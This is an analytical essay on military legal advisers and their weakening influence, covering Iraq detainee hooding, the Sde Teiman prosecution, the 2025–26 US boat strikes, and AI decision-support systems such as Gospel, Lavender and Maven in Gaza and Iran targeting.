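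The 2005 act also protects interrogators who used officially authorised techniques, if they did not know the techniques were unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is an important factor in that defence. The defence is fair to a junior interrogator, who can hardly be expected to overrule the Justice Department. But, like the one Dinstein proposes for commanders, it gives officials a reason to prefer a permissive lawyer.

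The public waited much longer for a full account. The Senate committee approved its report in November 2008 and released it in April 2009, after a declassification review. In his statement on the release, *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, committee chairman Levin (2009) accused senior officials of trying to shift the blame for abuse to low-ranking soldiers.

### Nicholas Mercer and the hooding of prisoners in Iraq

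British forces had a clearer rule. In 1972 Edward Heath's government banned five techniques that interrogators had used in Northern Ireland, including hooding and stress positions. In late March 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Mercer, the senior legal adviser to the British division in southern Iraq, visited an interrogation site and saw rows of hooded prisoners in stress positions. He objected in writing to his general. In 2011 the Baha Mousa Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir William Gage, published a detailed account of what followed.

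The interrogators answered that they were following British practice. They reported to the national headquarters in Qatar, not to Mercer's division, so his general could not simply overrule them. Some other officers and lawyers thought hooding was lawful if its purpose was security, for example to stop prisoners from seeing a military site. The ICRC also complained, and in early April commanders ordered the hooding to stop.

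Mercer had won the argument, but the order was mainly oral. The inquiry found that it did not reach everyone, and that the units that took over in the summer did not learn of it properly. A written order in May told troops not to cover prisoners' faces, but many of the soldiers who handled prisoners did not receive it either. In September, soldiers of the Queen's Lancashire Regiment in Basra hooded a hotel receptionist called Baha Mousa for almost 24 of the 36 hours they held him, and beat him. He died with 93 injuries. The inquiry blamed the Ministry of Defence for having no adequate interrogation doctrine by 2003, which had allowed the army largely to forget the 1972 ban.

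More than five months passed between Mercer's objection and Mousa's death, so lack of time does not explain this failure either. Mercer had persuaded the commanders then in charge, but to protect later prisoners, someone had to add the ban to the training and standing orders of units that had not yet arrived.

Mercer lost a second argument outright. He advised that European human rights law protected the prisoners, but government lawyers told him that the attorney general disagreed. In 2007 the House of Lords held that the Human Rights Act covered a prisoner who died in a British military detention facility, as Mousa had. As at Guantánamo, the lawyer closer to the prisoners read the law better, but the central government's opinion prevailed until it was too late to help the prisoners.

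### Sde Teiman: the lawyer as prosecutor

Israel's Military Advocate General advises the army and also decides whether to prosecute its soldiers, a power that Mercer and the TJAGs lacked in these disputes. In July 2024 military police detained reservists on suspicion of abusing a Palestinian prisoner at Sde Teiman, a base in southern Israel where the army held people from Gaza. Protesters, including members of parliament, broke into the base. In August an Israeli television channel broadcast security footage of the alleged assault.

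Military prosecutors charged five reservists in February 2025 with causing serious injury, including broken ribs, a punctured lung and a wound to the rectum. The men denied the charges. In a separate case that month, a reservist received seven months in prison for beating bound detainees at the base.

The lawyer responsible for the prosecution, Military Advocate General Major General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, resigned over the case on 31 October 2025 and admitted that she had approved the release of the footage. She said she had wanted to counter false propaganda against the army's legal authorities. Police arrested her within days on suspicion of offences including breach of trust and obstruction of justice, because her office had earlier told the Supreme Court that it could not find the source of the leak.

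Tomer-Yerushalmi's successor, Itay Offir, dropped the charges against the five reservists in March 2026. The army cited problems with the evidence, the prisoner's return to Gaza in October 2025, and the leak's effect on the chance of a fair trial. The criminal investigation of Tomer-Yerushalmi was still open then. Her formal independence had been enough for her to bring the case despite strong political opposition, but after the leak her opponents could present the whole prosecution as the work of a lawyer who had broken the law herself.

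### Whether resistance undermines civilian control

Some critics consider lawyers who resist their political superiors a danger in themselves. In *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, Sulmasy and Yoo (2007) argue that military lawyers undermined elected leaders after 2001. John Yoo wrote the opinion that displaced the working group's analysis, and Glenn Sulmasy was a Coast Guard judge advocate. They treat civilian leaders as the principal and the armed forces as the agent, which is "shirking" when it pursues its own preferences instead of the principal's.

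In their model, officers shirk when they expect to gain by it. The expected penalty is the chance that civilians discover the resistance, multiplied by the chance that they then punish it and by the severity of the punishment. Suppose obeying is worth 6 to an officer, resisting is worth 10 before any punishment, and a punishment would subtract 12. If discovery and punishment each have a one-in-two chance, the expected penalty is 3, so resisting is worth 7 and the officer resists. If punishment becomes certain after discovery, the expected penalty rises to 6, resisting is worth only 4, and the officer obeys.

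Sulmasy and Yoo add that an agent can exploit divisions among its principals. They report that some judge advocates apparently went secretly to private lawyers to encourage lawsuits over detainees, and that senior judge advocates testified in Congress against parts of the administration's plan for military trials. They list several possible responses, including having civilian lawyers supervise the legal corps more closely, cutting its budget, and removing, demoting or transferring lawyers who resist. Hegseth's dismissal of two Judge Advocates General in 2025 resembles the removals on this list.

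Part of their argument is right. Nobody elected the TJAGs, and their 2003 memos mixed legal analysis with predictions about public support and allied cooperation. Civilian leaders are entitled to reject such predictions. A lawyer who calls a policy illegal merely because it is unwise takes the decision away from elected leaders.

Hillman (2011), in *Mission Creep in Military Lawyering*, takes a more favourable view of judge advocates. She credits them with rejecting torture when other government lawyers failed to, and calls them a critical bulwark against abuse of authority by American forces. She also cites a reply to Sulmasy and Yoo by the law professor Victor Hansen, who criticised the Bush administration's claim that "everything changed" after the 2001 attacks.

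The better reply, I would argue on the constitutional text, is that Sulmasy and Yoo have left out one of the principals.

 

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and both the torture statute and the military's criminal code are acts of Congress. Lawyers who warned that simulated suffocation broke the torture statute were telling civilian officials in the executive branch what civilian legislators had enacted. Sulmasy and Yoo write that they need not settle whether the President has primary authority over military policy, but their charge that military lawyers shirked depends on the answer. If Congress is also a principal, a Judge Advocate General who answers questions at a Senate hearing is reporting to a superior. Their model measures shirking only by distance from civilian leaders' preferences, so it cannot distinguish a lawyer who correctly identifies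 a crime from one who invents a legal excuse. Under this model, an AI with legal side-constraints would be shirking every time it refused an unlawful order.

The events at Guantánamo do not fit the charge well either. The services sent their objections in November 2002 because the Joint Staff had asked for them. Mora was a civilian appointee, and he threatened only to sign a memo to another Pentagon lawyer. The working group's members disagreed with the OLC but had to accept its opinion. Tomer-Yerushalmi's leak is a much better example of what Sulmasy and Yoo fear, because she went outside the system whose rules she was supposed to enforce.

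Hillman, by contrast, worries that because judge advocates now do so many jobs for the armed forces, they may come to identify too closely with the institution and treat the law as a means to military goals. Beaver's memo fits that description better than it fits the claim that military lawyers are out of control.

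## The boat strikes of 2025 and 2026: advisers overruled and replaced

On 21 February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the TJAGs of the army and the air force. Just over six months later the armed forces began killing people on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. Many former military lawyers consider the campaign unlawful.

### Hegseth's reason

Hegseth said on Fox News that he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and do not act as "roadblocks". He also complained that a small, insulated group of officers had in effect been choosing one another for the top legal posts. He did not identify any incorrect advice that either officer had given.

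Hegseth's word "roadblock" could describe a lawyer who presents his own caution as law, to which a defence secretary may reasonably object, or one who correctly reports that an order is illegal. Hegseth did not distinguish the two. Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, by two former government lawyers, cites a CNN report that the army's judge advocate general, before being dismissed, had questioned the legality of some of President Trump's policies. That may have been a motive for the dismissal, but the CNN report doesn't establish it.

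Accounts differ on whether Hegseth fired the navy's top lawyer. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reports that he did, while Just Security reports that the post had been vacant since late 2024, with an acting officer filling it.

TJAGs do not advise commanders in the field, so the dismissals removed nobody from a strike cell. Any effect on operations was indirect. Every judge advocate could see that the heads of two legal corps had been dismissed, and Hegseth could now recommend their successors.

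### The objection at Southern Command

Government officials told The Intercept (*U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*) that Trump signed a secret directive in the summer of 2025 ordering the Pentagon to use force against certain Latin American drug cartels. In August Hegseth signed an order for special operations forces to sink suspected smuggling boats, destroy their cargo and kill their crews.

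In November 2025, NBC News reported that the top judge advocate at US Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, had objected before the first strike. In August he had warned that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose the troops to prosecution. NBC's six unnamed sources, who included current and former officials and congressional aides, said that more senior officials, some of them at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), had overruled him.

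Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that any Pentagon lawyer with knowledge of the operations, including those at Southern Command, had raised concerns with lawyers in the chain of command about the strikes conducted so far. That wording doesn't cover an objection made in August, when the strikes were still only a plan, so NBC's report and Parnell's statement could both be literally true.

Other reporting supports NBC. The Intercept (2025) wrote that the OLC produced its opinion amid mounting questions from senior military and civilian lawyers. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*, which relays a Washington Post report, dates the request for the opinion to July. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, however, the Pentagon's former acting general counsel, Charles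 Young, told senators that the legal justification came from a working group of lawyers from the CIA, the White House and the State, Justice and Defense Departments. Such a group could easily have approved the campaign over the objection of one command's lawyer. The lawyer probably did object, though nobody has published his words or shown how far up they went.

### The OLC opinion and the administration's case

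The opinion is still secret, but the government has had to describe its history in a lawsuit. Watzel (2026), an OLC official, says in the sworn *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* that White House lawyers who advise the National Security Council asked for the opinion. The OLC discussed its advice with senior lawyers from the White House and three other agencies several weeks before it finished the written opinion, dated 5 September 2025.

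The first strike took place on 2 September. In *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Government's Motion*, Clayton and Aronoff (2026) acknowledge for the government that the strike and the President's decision to use force came before the final memo. They see no inconsistency, because the OLC had already given its advice. But whoever finished the memo knew that a negative answer would mean American forces had just killed people unlawfully.

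In public statements and briefings to Congress, officials have defended the strikes as follows. The cartels are organised, violent groups, and the administration has designated some of them as terrorist organisations. Their drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, which the President regards as an attack on the country, so he has determined that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with them, the legal term for a war between a state and an armed group. In a war, forces may destroy military objectives without first trying to arrest anyone. The Intercept (2026) reports that the OLC counts the drugs themselves as military objectives because the cartels earn revenue from selling them.

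Officials add that the President, as commander in chief, can order such strikes without Congress because the strikes serve important national interests and are too limited to count as a war in the constitutional sense. They have also told Congress that the strikes are not covered by the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The administration argues that there are no "hostilities" when the people on the boats cannot endanger American forces. If all this is right, troops who carry out the strikes are no more guilty of murder than other soldiers who kill lawfully in war.

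The argument has precedents. The United States has treated al-Qaeda, which is not a state, as its enemy in an armed conflict since 2001. It bombed Islamic State's oil trucks because the oil paid for the group's war. Earlier presidents also used force without asking Congress, as in Libya in 2011.

Just Security's contributors answer that the strikes have no legal basis even if the administration's factual claims are all true. Under the usual test, an armed conflict with a non-state group requires an organised armed group and sustained fighting. Al-Qaeda had attacked American cities, and Islamic State was fighting to hold territory. Smugglers in a speedboat, by contrast, are committing a serious crime but not fighting anyone, and the deaths the President cites come from drugs that people bought and took. Without an armed conflict, peacetime rules apply and the government must try to arrest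 suspects first, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, argues in *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

The comparison with the oil trucks also assumes that the groups behind the boats are fighting a war, which the administration needs to prove. If they aren't, their money isn't sustaining a war effort. Even if the cargo is a lawful target, the person transporting it may not be, and the same difficulty arose with Islamic State's drivers.

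The critics have the stronger case, judging by the arguments that officials have made public. The secret memo may contain better arguments, but members of Congress who have read it are divided, and some were more worried afterward. The ACLU quotes one senator as calling it "broad enough to authorize just about anything".

### Two questions, decided in two places

The legal case for any one strike depends on four claims:

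1. The United States is in an armed conflict with the group.
2. The group's drugs are a military objective.
3. This boat is carrying drugs for the group.
4. The attack respects the rules on proportionality, precautions and people who are out of the fight.

The first claim determines whether the law of armed conflict applies at all, and the other three concern what that law permits. The OLC settled the first two for the whole campaign. That left the lawyer in the command to check the last two, the only ones that vary from boat to boat.

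Washington normally decides the first question, whether the country may resort to force. Just Security's contributors, who condemn the strikes, agree that this is a high-level decision that operational commands do not make. Few people would want every headquarters lawyer to decide separately whether the country is at war. Usually, though, the senior lawyers who advise on the decision draw heavily on career specialists and judge advocates. The contributors cite reports that lawyers at the Pentagon and the combatant commands had no meaningful part in reviewing these strikes.

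Commanders receive the legal opinion as an order. In April 2026 Senator Tim Kaine asked General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, what could justify striking boats without evidence of drugs on board. Caine replied that a classified order to Southern Command defined a legally valid target, and that commanders were "rigorously following that legal opinion". The exchange appears in a court filing, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026).

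Most people following the opinion cannot have read it. Clayton and Aronoff told the court that only four copies exist in the executive branch, all on paper. The Pentagon keeps its copy in a safe in the general counsel's office, and only a limited number of senior officials and military leaders, or their lawyers, have seen it. Most judge advocates who work on the strikes therefore probably receive the opinion's conclusions without its reasoning or assumptions.

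The assumptions matter because, as Watzel confirms, the memo has an attached statement of facts that the OLC's clients supplied. Kaine has read both the opinion and the files on roughly the first 46 strikes, and he told Caine there was "a profound mismatch" between the opinion's assumptions and what was happening. Kaine opposes the campaign, and outsiders cannot check his claim because the files are classified. But a lawyer in the operations centre would be well placed to notice such a mismatch if she were allowed to see the OLC's assumptions.

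Watzel defends the secrecy by arguing that officials who feared publication would ask for vaguer, spoken advice or none at all. That is a fair concern, since some lawyers in the dispute over interrogation seem to have avoided writing anything down. But it is a much stronger reason to keep the memo from the public than from judge advocates with security clearances who have to apply it.

The orders also make the third claim easier to satisfy. The Intercept reports that Pentagon briefers have told other officials that the military need not identify everyone it kills. The briefers said it has to show only a connection to a listed group or an "affiliate", a label the officials consider quite broad.

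Suppose a judge advocate is watching live video of a boat carrying four men and some large packages. She can ask how the analysts linked the boat to a listed group, and whether any of the men might be a passenger or there against his will. If the only evidence is a phone call from six months ago, she can say the link is too weak, and the commander may let the boat go. But if she says the men are criminal suspects whom the Coast Guard should arrest, she is disputing the first claim, which her superiors consider settled.

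Serving judge advocates told CNN that even officials who disagree with an OLC opinion cannot defy it, according to Raw Story. One added, "No JAG is trying to rock the boat or get noticed." In court, the Department of Justice (2026) has described the memo as advice that helped to inform the President's decision, and denied that it is "working law". Both descriptions may be sincere, because the President is free to reject the advice, but for a lieutenant colonel it is close to a command, with or without Executive Order 14215.

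The opinion reportedly also concludes that troops who take part will not face prosecution. According to Stein and colleagues' summary of his remarks, Representative Jim Himes, who has read the opinion, said that officers will therefore obey orders to carry out strikes even if they think those orders unlawful. Dinstein thought that fear of prosecution was one of the main reasons commanders listen to their lawyers. The OLC's assurance removes much of that fear, and therefore some of the lawyers' influence. The opinion binds no foreign court and a later administration could withdraw it, but anyone who had relied on it would have a strong defence.

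### The second strike of 2 September

The first boat the Americans attacked had eleven people on board, according to the administration. Two of them survived the first missile and climbed onto the overturned hull. Admiral Frank Bradley, who then headed the Joint Special Operations Command, was directing the operation from Fort Bragg in North Carolina, with his staff judge advocate in the room. He had consulted her before the first strike. About 45 minutes after that strike, he consulted her again and ordered a second one. Three more missiles killed the two men and sank what was left of the boat.

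The only account of her answer is third-hand. A member of Congress told The Intercept anonymously that Bradley had said in a classified briefing that she deemed the second strike lawful. According to the same person, Bradley also said there was some initial debate but no dissent by the time he gave the order. His command confirmed on the record only that he "sought advice from his lawyer and then made a decision", which would also be true if she had objected. It refused to make her available for an interview. One former Defense Department colleague of hers said they would be "completely shocked" if she thought the strikes lawful, but based this on what any competent judge advocate would know, not on knowledge of what she had told Bradley. Huntley, the former adviser to special operations task forces, told the reporters that nobody could be certain without hearing from her.

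Her exact words matter because her answer would have depended on what Bradley asked. The Pentagon's law of war manual describes shipwrecked people as helpless and calls it "dishonorable and inhumane" to attack them. People who saw the video say that the men waved at the aircraft. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking said that he did not see this as a "two-arm surrender". Four former judge advocates rejected that defence, and two of them called it ridiculous. The defence is also irrelevant, because shipwrecked people are protected whether or not they surrender, as long as they do not resume fighting. If Bradley asked only whether the men had surrendered, his lawyer could have given a defensible answer that did not make the strike lawful.

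He may instead have asked whether he could destroy the wreck. The White House later said the second strike was meant to make sure the boat was destroyed. If drugs are a military objective and some were still in the hull, a lawyer might treat the hull as the target and the men's deaths as incidental. That would be a poor argument when nobody was about to recover the drugs and a rescue was possible. But it would follow from the OLC's second claim, and it shows how an answer from Washington can shape questions supposedly left to the command.

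This lawyer had up to 45 minutes, long enough to telephone the Pentagon, so lack of time was not the problem. Liddick had to answer his commander almost at once.

The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order, before the operation, to kill everyone on board. Hegseth denied it, and so did Bradley, according to lawmakers who heard Bradley's briefing. Hegseth also said he had left the room before the second strike.

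American forces seem to have treated later survivors differently. In October 2025 they rescued two men from a semi-submersible and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Later that month they alerted the Mexican navy to a man clinging to wreckage, though searchers did not find him. An official briefed on the strikes took the change as proof that the military knew the killings on 2 September were wrong. Publicity may have contributed, since The Intercept had reported in September that a follow-up attack had killed survivors. Legal advice may have too. If so, lawyers in the command were still able to enforce the rules on shipwrecked people, even though the strikes continued.

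### Reassignments, retirements and advice to retire

On the day of the first strike, the Associated Press reported that Hegseth had approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, in groups of 150. Only about 25 started work that October, and none of them is reported to have come from a strike cell. A transfer of 600 would still be a large loss for a legal service of several thousand and would probably leave the remaining lawyers less time to question a plan.

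In November six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former intelligence officers, released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. CNN reported that Caine then asked his legal counsel, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, what officers should do if they received an unlawful order. Widmar reportedly answered that an officer unsure whether an order was lawful should consult a lawyer, and that one who concluded it was unlawful should consider asking to retire.

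The advice to retire has some merit, because retiring spares an officer a court-martial if he has misread the law and avoids a public quarrel between generals and elected leaders. But officers have a duty to refuse a clearly criminal order, and retiring does not stop someone else from carrying it out. An officer can also retire without leaving any record of why. Alberto Mora got results in 2003 by staying in his job and threatening to sign a memo. CNN's account is second-hand, and Widmar may have said more about refusing than it reports.

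Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, retired in late 2025 with two years of his term remaining, and Just Security cites reports that he had questioned the legality of the strikes. In July 2026, Widmar announced that he too would leave early, nearly a year before the end of his term. He told Rutledge he was leaving "for personal reasons", after living apart from his wife for two years. There is no evidence that he had another motive.

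When lawyers leave, whatever their motives, the silence of those who remain is harder to interpret. Huntley told The Intercept that a lawyer who repeatedly disputed the basis of a months-long campaign would not stay in the post for long, because commanders usually have such lawyers reassigned. If four of ten lawyers on a campaign think it unlawful, and two of them move to other jobs while the other two keep quiet, the commander will hear no objections, although two of the original ten still object in private. Hegseth's memo of March 2026 could have a similar effect higher up, because it would give TJAGs more authority over operational law after he had already dismissed two of them.

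### Congress, the courts and the death toll

Congress has mostly asked for information. After a classified briefing on 1 October 2025, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker, and its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, asked Hegseth for any written OLC opinion. The administration let members of Congress and their staff read the opinion in mid-November. Reed later complained that for months the Pentagon had not mentioned the two survivors of the first strike in its briefings, and that senators had learned about them from the press. He asked for the audio, transcripts and chat logs from the day of the strike, which might show what the staff judge advocate said.

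The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said in December that he wanted to hear from the lawyer too. Six other lawmakers and congressional aides told The Intercept that they knew of no briefing by her. That month Congress also used the annual defence bill to tie part of Hegseth's travel budget to the release of unedited strike footage to lawmakers, according to the Washington Examiner's *ACLU sues DOJ for ‘immediate’ release of legal opinion*. Resolutions to stop the strikes failed in both chambers. Congress has the clearest authority to reject the claim that the country is at war with the cartels, but it has not done so.

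Efforts to publish the opinion have made the most progress in court. The ACLU and two other groups sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act in December 2025. On 30 September 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled that the Pentagon had "treated the Memo as its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes", according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). He rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy, the privileges for internal deliberations and attorney-client communications, and ordered the government to give him the opinion to read in private, as Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*.

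The government asked him to reconsider. It also continues to claim a separate privilege for advice to the President. That claim may depend on how widely officials shared the memo, so the more judge advocates the government allows to read it, the harder it may be to keep secret. The ACLU filed its latest reply on 20 November, according to *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* (Kalmbacher, 2026). The memo has not yet been released.

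The strikes have become less frequent but have not stopped. The advocacy group WOLA (2025), which keeps a running tally, counts 249 people killed in 70 strikes up to 30 November 2026. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, give the same death toll and count at least 81 destroyed vessels, since one strike can hit several. Almost half the deaths came in 2025, according to StoptheDrugWar.org's *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause*, and none were recorded in July 2026. The total includes 23 people who survived a strike but were never recovered. The latest strike, on 30 November, killed six people in the Caribbean. Southern Command said their boat was trafficking drugs but released no evidence.

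Engelmayer can make the government publish its reasons, but his case does not require him to decide whether they are right. A court might have to decide that in a second lawsuit, which the ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights are bringing on behalf of two families from Trinidad and Tobago whose relatives died in one of the strikes. To decide whether the killings were wrongful, the court may have to decide whether there was an armed conflict, a question that the lawyers in the command could not reopen. It could also avoid the question, for example by holding that the government is immune from the suit or that such decisions belong to the President and Congress.

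## Legal review where AI already helps choose targets

Legal review can also weaken even when every lawyer keeps their job and no superior rejects their advice. Israeli forces in Gaza and American forces in Iran have used AI to propose and rank targets faster than analysts could by hand, and someone still has to decide whether each target is lawful. Specialists call this software a decision-support system because it gathers, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a human. Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from unnamed soldiers and officials, and the Israeli army denies some of it.

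### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) combines intelligence from many sources and proposes places to attack. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, relays reports that its proposals include the likely number of civilian casualties. An analyst confirms the target, and a commander approves or rejects it. The research institute GRIP (2025) writes that Gospel generates up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to identify about 50 a year. The first figure doesn't show how many proposals led to an attack.

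In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the army was using Lavender to identify people as targets for assassination (Fortune, 2024). The Guardian reported that the database listed 37,000 alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites +972's claim that the army tolerated an apparent misidentification rate of 10 per cent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

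The Israeli army, or IDF, told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described its software as tools that help analysts organise intelligence. The army has also defended its use of Lavender for that purpose, so the dispute is more about how much targeting decisions depend on the tool's output than about whether the tool exists.

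The IDF says its procedures require a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. Lawyers become involved later. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that legal advisers and senior intelligence officers examine the AI-generated recommendations in a "target room". Mimran adds that the lawyers and the commander "at times" reject a target and send it back, but that phrase doesn't indicate how often this happens.

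Other reports are hard to reconcile with careful analysis. *Testing the Limits*, by the former OpenAI researcher Sarah Shoker and the law professor Jessica Dorsey, cites a report that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from the list of 37,000. At that speed, one person could get through the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days. These reports may not contradict the army's rules, because requiring a human check does not determine how long the check lasts.

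### Maven in the Iran war

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that staff can plan a strike in this one program, doing in minutes what used to take hours or days. Maven can suggest targets and help to rank the ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents. Air Force Times cites reports that Claude also ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. If so, a judge advocate may now receive a legal argument from the same software that summarised the facts.

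The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, American forces had struck more than 3,000 targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*. Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits its AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day, and that it struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

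Lawyers may have seen some of the targets counted in these figures before the day of the attack. Albergotti's sources describe a list of fixed targets that US Central Command has compiled over decades and that military lawyers can scrutinise. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's procedure, a lawyer should also take part when the command validates a target, and in the operations centre when a new target appears. How closely the command followed this procedure in Iran, and with how many lawyers, is not public.

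### Minutes per target

Suppose ten lawyers each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets, for a total of 4,800 minutes a day. The table shows how many minutes they would have for each target at four rates. The Kosovo rate is the nearly 2,000 fixed targets that European Command reviewed in 1999, averaged over the eleven weeks of bombing.

| Rate | Targets a day | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
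| Fixed targets reviewed for Kosovo | 26 | 185 |
| Reported maximum output of Gospel | 100 | 48 |
| Average number struck in Iran, first 38 days | 342 | 14 |
| Reported output of the American systems in Iran | 1,000 | 5 |

The command would need 100 lawyers to give each of 1,000 daily targets the 48 minutes available at Gospel's rate. These are rough estimates, and the 48 minutes assumes a staff of ten lawyers. Lawyers would have less time per target if they also had to watch live strikes, and more if they had reviewed many of the targets before the war.

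Commands can also divide the time unequally, because some targets, such as a missile launcher in an empty desert, raise few legal questions. If the ten lawyers spent one minute on each of 900 simple targets, they would have 39 minutes for each of the other 100. This is sensible if someone can tell in advance which targets are simple, but a building that the database lists as part of a naval base looks simple even if it has become a school.

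### Facts the lawyer cannot check

Huntley tested a target by asking the analyst how old a report was and how reliable its source was. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as giving people in Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Huntley's questions are harder to answer about a score, and the analyst may not know why a person's score is high. Human Rights Watch also found that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

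The IDF responds that analysts must examine each target independently of the software. If they do, the lawyer can question someone who has studied the target. If the analyst has spent only 20 seconds on the file, the lawyer still sees a recommendation confirmed by a human, and may reasonably take this for two separate checks even though the analyst has added little to the software's.

Summaries by a language model create a milder form of the same problem. A model might condense forty intelligence reports into a page and leave out that the only report on a particular building is ten years old. The lawyer could find the date by opening the original reports, but not with only five minutes before the next target.

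### Judgements that arrive as numbers

Proportionality has no fixed ratio, but much of the work of assessing it produces numbers. Under IDF regulations, a strike may need approval from a more senior officer if the estimated civilian harm exceeds a threshold. The IDF calls this standard practice in Western militaries, and the threshold resembles the cutoff that American doctrine contained until 2018. The IDF also says that commanders must still assess the proportionality of every strike.

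Shoker and Dorsey fear that the number replaces that assessment. They argue that turning judgements that depend on context into thresholds and predictions steers commanders towards the choices the software favours. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems already help identify, select and nominate targets, and may displace human judgement in decisions with legal consequences.

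Suppose the threshold for senior approval is five expected civilian deaths, and the software estimates four for a strike on a low-ranking lookout. A junior commander can approve the strike, and a hurried lawyer may notice only that four is less than five. But killing four civilians to remove a lookout could easily be excessive. The threshold also applies to each strike separately, so a hundred such strikes, expected to kill 400 civilians in total, would not need a senior officer's approval.

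The practice is older than AI, and the estimates can help lawyers. In the example of the radio command post, the estimates allowed the lawyer to argue for a midday strike. They do harm when a commander treats them as the answer, which is more likely when they arrive a thousand at a time.

Whoever sets these thresholds therefore has a great deal of influence. A Washington Post article republished by the NZ Herald cites a critic who noted that the IDF appeared to have become willing to accept more civilian casualties during the Gaza war. If a command raises its threshold from five to ten, many strikes no longer go to a senior officer, even though no lawyer has changed an opinion. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, recommends that standing orders specify who may change the settings for damage estimates, no-strike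 lists and rules of engagement. Legal advisers with only minutes for each target could probably do more good by reviewing those settings, because a correction or a mistake there would affect every later strike.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. The building had once been part of the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a military investigation had preliminarily attributed the strike to outdated targeting data.

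In a letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the data on the site as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating the site as a target. Zachary Cohen of CNN (not the army captain who wrote about lawyers' evaluations) reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to provide targets quickly at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. This evidence suggests that people ignored a useful warning from the software.

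Accounts differ on whether AI also contributed to the mistake. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who built the target list, saying that analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear but refers to an AI-generated target list that included the building. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. In October 2026 the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

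These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If analysts left the school in the database as a military building, Maven could have recommended it as a target because of their mistake, and a reviewer could then have taken the recommendation as new evidence that the entry was correct.

Even less is known about legal review. Albergotti's sources say that military lawyers could scrutinise the target list, but that does not establish whether or when one looked at this entry. None of these accounts mentions a lawyer objecting or a commander overruling one. A lawyer who saw only the label "naval base" would probably have approved the target, but one who saw the alert could have insisted on a newer photograph, even without knowing about the school. The Pentagon's law of war manual, which Ezekannagha quotes, lists reviewing previously approved targets "at reasonable intervals" among the precautions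 a force can take.

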